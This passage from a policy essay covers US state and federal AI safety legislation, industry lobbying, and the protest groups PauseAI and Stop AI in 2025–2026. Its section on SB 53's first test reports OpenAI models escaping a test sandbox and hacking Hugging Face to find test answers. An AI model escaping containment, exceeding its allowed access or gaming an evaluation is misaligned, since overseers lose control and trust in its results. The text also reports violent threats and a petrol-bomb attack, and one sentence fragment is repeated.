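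New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), that version would have barred releases of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it, and the version she signed in March 2026 closely follows SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's and gave its financial regulator power to write further rules.

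| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No |
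| Shutdown ability and yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in late 2026 | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

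### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin is general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. Among other things, OpenAI wanted Encode's private communications about SB 53. Calvin waited until October to speak publicly, because he did not want to distract from the bill before Newsom signed it. OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

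Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas arose from the company's legal fight with Musk, who had sued to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional for-profit business. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether they were coordinating with Musk.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk funded Encode, since the company was defending itself against him and he has given money to AI safety causes. Encode said that he did not fund it. Kwon's explanation does not account for the request about SB 53, which was unrelated to OpenAI's corporate structure. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great."

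A subpoena is costly for a small group even if the group never hands over a document. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog the Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover it because of OpenAI's subpoena. In resource mobilization terms, the company was draining its critics' money and time, whatever its motive. The subpoenas did not stop Encode's campaign, and they made a dispute over disclosure rules more appealing to newspapers.

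### The first test of SB 53

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The models were being tested on their hacking skills and broke in to look for the answers. Around 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law mainly covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and makes an exception for safety evaluations. The late amendment that required actual harm therefore probably affected the outcome.

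Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he has a good case. Under the bill, a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour or a critical failure of a developer's controls could be a safety incident, and the reporting rule had no exception for tests. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that stealing test answers did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

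The missing audits are a clearer loss. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only over 18 days, and they agreed not to judge whether its safeguards had worked. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have demanded the full safety plan and auditor's report. Instead, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November for endangering and misleading the public. He complained that the company had answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted documents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

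### Whether the price was the demand itself

SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release unreasonably dangerous models, while SB 53 requires them to describe their precautions and follow them. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is a gain, but a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, though competition may explain this better than the law does. The $1 million penalty is also small, at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the full rules.

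The defeat of SB 1047 still helped to produce SB 53. Newsom had said in his veto message that he agreed with Wiener's aim, and he would have found it awkward to reject a bill that followed his own experts' advice. SB 1047 also made SB 53 look mild. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found no such effect from a radical agenda alone, but they tested members of the public, whereas a company's lobbyists compare a bill with what might pass in its place. Companies may instead have relaxed their opposition simply because SB 53 required so little of them. Politicians similarly diluted the nuclear freeze, but it never became law.

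Because SB 53 was already law, the debate after the hack turned to strengthening it. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory outside verification, auditors stationed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In December PYMNTS reported that lawmakers wanted to require such auditors (*California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Audits and shutdown, the two main things SB 53 had left out, were thus under discussion again two years after the veto of SB 1047. Representatives Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets, and Khanna still wanted federal regulation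 instead.

Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California. SB 53 has not yet had a lasting influence. Newsom, who signed it, leaves office in January 2027, and the federal government is trying to override state laws like it.

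## The campaign to block state AI laws

Few companies would build one AI model for California and another for Texas, so a rule in one large state can bind the whole industry. Accelerationists could fight such rules state by state or ask Congress to override them all at once. An override became realistic when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, the venture capitalist David Sacks, wanted a single light federal standard. Over the next two years, accelerationists and their allies tried to block state laws through a budget bill, the annual defence bill, an executive order and a regulatory agency, but none of these attempts produced a statute.

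### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the idea at a hearing in May 2025, where Sam Altman of OpenAI told him that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Later that month the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which contained a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban drew little opposition until after that vote, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said that she had not known about the ban and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

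Republicans chose the budget bill because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to end debate. The procedure allows only measures that affect federal spending or revenue, so senators turned the ban into a condition for funding. Only states that held back from regulating AI would receive certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

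In late June, Cruz agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban. It cut the term to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops AI tools from copying an artist's voice without consent. But the exempt laws still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Because a law written to control AI burdens AI by design, opponents expected companies to challenge the exempt laws too. After Steve Bannon and others complained to her office, Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate Press Gallery's log *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) records that the Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. by 99 votes to 1.

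The margin overstates opposition to the ban. Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost, and the only senator to vote against it, Thom Tillis, opposed the whole budget bill. In Brown and O'Brien (2025), *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media says only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it could survive. Cruz claimed the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it.

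That is doubtful. Removing the ban took 51 votes, and the Democrats and their allies had 47. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as Republican rebels, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. If the Democrats and their allies had voted together, those four would have been enough without Blackburn. The accelerationists were losing, though probably by a small margin.

### Who defeated it

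State officials had the most direct reason to object, because the ban would have taken away their powers. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, formerly Trump's press secretary, and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Forty state attorneys general also opposed the ban, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years.

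Parents were the most powerful speakers against the ban on state AI laws. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity. Musicians wanted to defend the ELVIS Act. On 30 June more than 130 organisations signed a letter to Senate leaders opposing the ban. They included Encode and the Future of Life Institute from the AI safety community, the research institute Data & Society, the American Federation of Teachers, the Music Artists Coalition, the NAACP and several conservative Christian groups. Safety and ethics advocates who had quarrelled over open letters in 2023 agreed on this one.

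The letter was about children, artists and consumers, and did not mention extinction, which some safety advocates noticed. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on LessWrong, complained that Blackburn was worried about the wrong threats, but agreed with her that Congress should not stop states from doing a job it had failed to do. Unlike Benford's peace groups, which shared a fear but not a remedy, the moratorium's opponents agreed on what to do despite having very different fears, which is easier when the task is to stop a bill.

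Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, saw the outcome as a sign that an "unlikely coalition", united by shared stakes rather than ideology, could go on to challenge the concentration of power in AI. The evidence since then is mixed. Preemption has drawn opposition from both parties each time it has returned, but the coalition has not united behind a federal law of its own.

Safety organisations helped organise the opposition, but Republican senators had little reason to fear them. Republican governors and conservative commentators had much more influence over the few votes that mattered.

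### The split on the right

Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) described the disagreement among Republicans as a schism, but the two sides are better described as factions because nobody left the party. One faction included technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel, officials such as Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and allies in Congress led by Cruz. The other included nationalist populists such as Bannon, Greene and the activist Mike Davis.

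The investors' side argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump and an executive at an AI start-up, said the ban would stop California and New York from handing the future to "Communist China". Supporters also argued that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. The interstate argument is their strongest, because a national company may have to follow the strictest state's rules even in states whose voters never chose them.

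Davis went on Bannon's show to denounce an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Many conservatives distrusted technology companies because they believed social media firms had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections. Others defended states' right to govern themselves. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, answered the patchwork argument by pointing out that many industries already cope with different state and local rules. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said both factions wanted to beat China but disagreed about how to do it.

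Religious objections to superhuman AI made compromise harder. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favours caution, told Woolf that evangelicals object to anything that might supersede human beings, whom God made in his own image. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast and has written a book against transhumanism, called creating a superhuman mind one of the most "blasphemous" things anyone could attempt. The founders of e/acc had said they owed no particular allegiance to biological life. That idea appealed to some engineers, but it helped the investors' opponents in a party with many evangelical voters. Gebru and Torres object to the same transhumanist tradition from the left.

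Most of the people Woolf interviewed talked mainly about children, jobs and faith, and few mentioned losing control of a machine, although his title suggests that Trump's supporters had come round to AI safety.

talked mainly about children, jobs and faith, and few mentioned losing control of a machine.

Trump stayed out of the dispute. Davis texted him to advise neutrality. Cruz said that Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted that the president never publicly said anything specific about the ban. Studies of climate policy suggested that opponents of regulation gain most when a friendly party controls Congress. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025, but the accelerationists lost because only part of the party supported them.

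### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a firm bends the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic principally responsible for the wave of state bills, a "regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

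Dario Amodei replied in a statement a week later that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal standard and had supported California's SB 53 because Congress had not acted. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei saw no sense in harming start-ups, which are among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, although Sacks could argue that disclosure rules may lead to licensing. His claim about who caused the state bills is much weaker. Seventeen Republican governors had defended state laws that summer, and many of those laws covered children, deepfakes and musicians' voices, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings of catastrophe.

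### The defence bill and the executive order

The second attempt in Congress came that November. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This time Trump publicly called for one federal standard. But governors and populists still had the same objections, and in early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill would not include the measure.

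On 11 December 2025, Trump instead signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also required the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states with "onerous" laws would lose some federal broadband money. The White House said it would not target laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children, a concession to the coalition that had beaten the moratorium.

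An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, raised this objection within days. The administration could only use the order to threaten states with lawsuits and lost funding, and courts would decide whether those threats had any legal basis.

### Similar posts against a chip bill

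Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced AI chips to hostile countries. The bill got little attention until 15 January 2026, when about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking it on X. Trump had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China the day before.

Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared their posts. Eight accounts used a version of the same phrase about winning or losing the AI race, and seven claimed that the bill would strip Trump of power. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, an error that suggests copying. One post called the sponsors "degenerate Democrats", though every sponsor was a Republican. Another, by the activist Laura Loomer, named Amodei among the bill's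 supporters. Sacks reposted one of the attacks with the comment "Correct".

Several of the accounts had taken part in earlier campaigns run by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers to post. Model Republic did not find proof of payment for these posts, and it acknowledged that like-minded people might have shared talking points. Its publisher, the Midas Project, is a critic of AI companies, and OpenAI had subpoenaed it. The identical wording is still hard to explain as coincidence. In a follow-up, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston found similar posts in February against a Florida bill on data centres, again within 27 hours. A committee still passed that bill by 24 votes to 1.

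There is better evidence of payment in a different campaign. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, circulated a WIRED report that parenting influencers had praised American AI in posts for Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with Leading the Future. The influencers labelled the posts as advertisements but did not say who was paying.

The chip dispute also exposed a weakness in the case for preemption. Accelerationists said state laws would help China win, yet some of them opposed a bill to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Defenders of chip sales to China argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That position is coherent but hard to present as tough on China, and the populists had made toughness on China a test of loyalty.

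### Congress and the courts in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that state legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than the year before. An Illinois bill on catastrophic risk that also required independent audits passed almost unanimously.

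The report also said the White House had given no sign of carrying out its threats of lawsuits or lost funding, but this overlooks Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying people. EPIC said the replacement removed many important requirements for safety and testing. The suits probably added to the pressure to replace the law, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed it and might have weakened it anyway.

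In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a new legal theory that federal rules implicitly override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. No court had settled the question by late November.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to trade preemption for regulation. Their 269-page draft, published on 4 June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Prominent members of both parties attacked it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

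On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), large developers would have to manage catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report incidents. States could no longer impose new duties on developers in those areas, but could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

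The accelerationists' language had spread even to Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, who praised the bill for replacing a "fifty-state patchwork". But the bill demanded much more of companies than California's SB 53, which requires no audits. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

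*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. After the November elections, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", a federal standard that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. For accelerationists, that would defeat the purpose of preemption, since California could still go further than Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) notes that accelerationists will have less power to resist the proposal from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

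### What one administration gives

While accelerationists were trying to shield AI companies from state laws, the federal government began to intervene in the companies' releases. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. According to Mitchell in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, the order asked companies to give the government 30 days to examine a model before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

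On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice. Under SB 1047, which accelerationists had fought as an intolerable burden, California's attorney general would have had to go to court to get an order against a developer. The FRONTIER Act would give developers a hearing and a judge, and make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk.

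The episode also complicates Sacks's charge. If Anthropic had been trying to capture regulators, it had failed with the ones in Washington.

Trump's public position also kept shifting. In mid-September, Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reported, he answered Amodei's call for slower development with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Associated Press quoted him calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

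Trump still opposed strong regulation at the end of November, despite these remarks. But accelerationists had relied on his administration to keep government out of AI, and it had left them without a fixed rule. An official who can decline to regulate a model can also order its withdrawal, and a company has little protection without a statute. The next president can cancel the order against state laws as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI. Colorado's weaker law is the change most likely to outlast Trump, since it will stand unless the state's legislators change it again.

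## PauseAI, Stop AI and the dispute over confrontation

Street protest played almost no part in the fight over state AI laws. The few groups that demonstrate against AI companies are small, and most of their leaders came out of the AI safety community. The groups fell out early over whether to break the law. A threat in 2025 and a petrol bomb in 2026 made that dispute matter to people outside the protest movement.

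### PauseAI and its rules

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The name came from the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March, and the institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). The first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, but it does not oppose AI in general. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* suggested otherwise, supporters complained in the comments that most members consider themselves techno-optimists.

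Meindertsma runs an international coordinating body, and national groups organise their own protests. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher studying for a doctorate at Oxford, leads the British group. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on wild animal welfare.

PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal and counts damage to property as violence. Elmore told Goldman that it also vets volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid being associated with extreme views. These rules protect its reputation but limit its power, as Piven and Cloward's argument would suggest, because a lawful demonstration doesn't withhold anything an AI company needs. PauseAI US therefore depends on persuading politicians. In April 2026 it combined a demonstration on Capitol Hill with meetings with members of Congress.

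PauseAI's protests have usually been tiny. Elmore said in 2024 that people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. In September 2026 the German newspaper Walsroder Zeitung still asked, in the headline of an activist's profile, why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets (*PauseAI*, 2026). Two months later about 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally for a moratorium on advanced AI, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* reported (Mills, 2026). That was a large crowd for PauseAI, but the nuclear freeze campaign drew hundreds of thousands to Central Park in June 1982.

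### Stop AI breaks away

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over the idea of civil resistance, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). They founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter already had a long record of illegal protest, and had climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

A fellow organiser set out the plan that October in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. A few people would block the gate of an OpenAI building, go to jail, and block it again on their release until a judge kept them in custody. The organiser thought that small groups doing this at offices and data centres could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, but conceded in the same post that stopping AI would need many communities acting together.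 This is more realistic, because a few people blocking a door delay a company only until the police arrive. In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking OpenAI's doors. The prosecution brought more attention than the blockade had. That autumn someone working for the defence walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre where Sam Altman was speaking and served him with a subpoena.

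Both sides say they parted over tactics. PauseAI says its leaders would not let Kirchner and Reichstadter take illegal direct action, and Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." The expulsion was also a schism, though a very small one, because the two set up a rival group. Their goals differed somewhat as well. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to one kind of AI system, while the barricade post called for restrictions on the data, work, uses and hardware of AI generally. But nobody involved has given that as the reason for the break, and a group can accommodate disagreement about the remedy more easily than disagreement about going to jail.

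Balser's account of schisms, which stresses outside pressures, fits this case poorly. Neither side mentions a lost ally or a new source of money. A proposal from inside the group forced PauseAI's leaders to say yes or no.

Stop AI then fell out with much of the AI safety community. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, a murderer. In April another protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio. Meanwhile, Stop AI gained the support of Émile Torres, co-author of the TESCREAL critique and one of the best-known critics of the people who developed the extinction argument behind the group's protests. Torres shared Stop AI's hostility to AI companies and effective altruism, and appeared on the first episode of its podcast.

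Stop AI's internal disputes were partly about tone and people. Reichstadter left amid these disputes in August 2025. In October the members elected a new leader, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner's and talked about a global general strike. These departures were not a second schism, because they produced no rival organisation.

### Hunger strikes and a march

In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi held a week-long strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, and others fasted in India. Trazzi took Gandhi as a model. A short PauseAI protest had left him frustrated, and he told Transformer that the way to put pressure on a company was to come every day and be annoying.

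Hunger strikes usually target governments, which may fear being held responsible for a death. These strikes targeted companies, which had less reason to give way, and no leading lab paused. But a hunger strike suits a movement with few members, since it is legal and one person can attract as much coverage as a modest rally. The strikes were more confrontational than PauseAI's protests but did not involve the civil disobedience that had split the group.

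Trazzi next organised Stop the AI Race, a march that began outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on a Saturday in March 2026. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Elmore spoke, as did Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Members of Stop AI also attended the lawful march, despite the group's split from PauseAI.

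The marchers asked the heads of AI companies to commit to a pause if every other company did the same. This removes the excuse that a lab cannot stop while its rivals carry on, and a chief executive gives up almost nothing by agreeing. For the same reason, the demand gives a crowd little to be angry about. The pause would also require some way of checking that every company had stopped. Stop the AI Race rallied again on 17 September outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

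### The lockdown and the petrol bomb

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers told the police that Kirchner, then 27, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Stop AI said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. It condemned him and said that it had warned the authorities and the AI companies. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run* reported that the police had warned that Kirchner was armed and dangerous. He disappeared, leaving his laptop and phone behind. In mid-April 2026 he was still missing, and no court had tested the allegations against him.

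PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, and repeated its commitment to nonviolence and the law. Transformer pointed out that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man now accused of the threats.

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate, and nobody was hurt, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Prosecutors allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman and was carrying a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives. According to the complaint, he had written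 about "our impending extinction".

Moreno-Gama faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). In state court, he pleaded not guilty on 5 May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel, in case he had help (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). On 8 July, the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). Two other people arrested within 48 hours of the fire, over shots fired at the same house, reportedly had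 no connection with him.

Moreno-Gama had posted in both groups' public forums. PauseAI said he had joined its chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence. One, from December 2025, read: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told firmly that it would, and stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

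### Who was to blame, and what changed

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety, told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when an anxious follower takes extreme action. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore had never advocated violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that campaigns for regulation are very different from attempts to destroy technology by force, and that ignoring people's concerns can push some of them towards violence. Defenders of the movement add that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have produced little violence against oil executives.

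The climate comparison is only partly reassuring. Climate change unfolds over generations, and thousands of companies and politicians are responsible for it. Some AI safety advocates expect extinction within a few years and blame a handful of people they can name, which makes it easier for someone to choose a target. But two cases, one involving a psychosis defence, cannot establish how often such warnings lead to violence. The journalist Brian Merchant, quoted in Aventine's *Welcome to the AI Backlash* (2026), found that many of the people cheering the attack online did not fear extinction and saw the suspect as acting for ordinary people against the rich. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gives people an alternative to violence.

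No published study has measured what either incident did to public opinion or to donations. Aventine summarised a review of 13 American polls from the months before and around the attack, in which 77 percent of respondents worried that AI could be a risk to humanity and 80 percent supported regulation even if it slowed progress. Those figures cannot isolate the effect of one crime. The PauseAI rally in November 2026 was several times the size of the march in March, so the attack evidently did not stop protests from growing, though they might have grown faster without it.

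Studies of radical flanks suggest that moderates benefit when the public can tell them from the radicals. That is difficult here because newspaper readers can easily confuse the names PauseAI and Stop AI. After the attack, both groups had to answer for a man who belonged to neither.

The Center for AI Safety had already acted to protect its reputation. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a former television producer who hosted a podcast about extinction, as director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the labs and burn them down. Sherman regretted the words and said he had meant that the public, once it understood the danger, would reasonably want the work shut down. The center said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values.

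The center could hardly have kept Sherman by its own standards. Its influence depends on scientists and officials who would not want to explain the clip, and after April 2026 it would have kept coming up in interviews. But Sherman was one of the few people in the field who could talk to a general audience, and he went on to do so outside the center. A professional organisation will have trouble speaking to the public if it drops anyone who talks like an angry ordinary person.

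### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht made the fullest case against popular organising in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). Leicht argues that a movement's supporters rally around a simple demand and treat any change to it as a betrayal, but nobody yet knows which AI policies will turn out to be useful. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of computing power, would by now be defending a demand that technical progress had made unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but AI safety leaders would have no agreed measure to justify a change of course, since reductions in extinction risk cannot be counted.

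Leicht expects the movement to take up other causes, because worries about jobs, the environment or corporate power lead to demands that are easier to understand. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that did nothing about dangerous systems.

Leicht also argues that if donors manufacture a movement, officials will stop treating public concern as a sign of how other voters feel. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous. And because the same donors may fund both protesters and policy experts, opponents will blame the experts for what the protesters do. Leicht would prefer several narrow groups that represent real constituencies, such as young people, artists or workers. Leicht's model is Encode, which made progress by pairing youth advocacy with legislation against child sexual abuse material.

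The accusation that Leicht predicted appeared in September 2026 on the conservative website Legal Insurrection. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) was about protests in San Francisco, outside OpenAI's office in Bellevue and in Poland. The Future of Life Institute's support for PauseAI gives the accusation some basis. But Marc Andreessen had already dismissed warnings about AI as propaganda paid for with "dark money", and hostile writers would probably have said the same of any campaign with a donor.

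### The case for one

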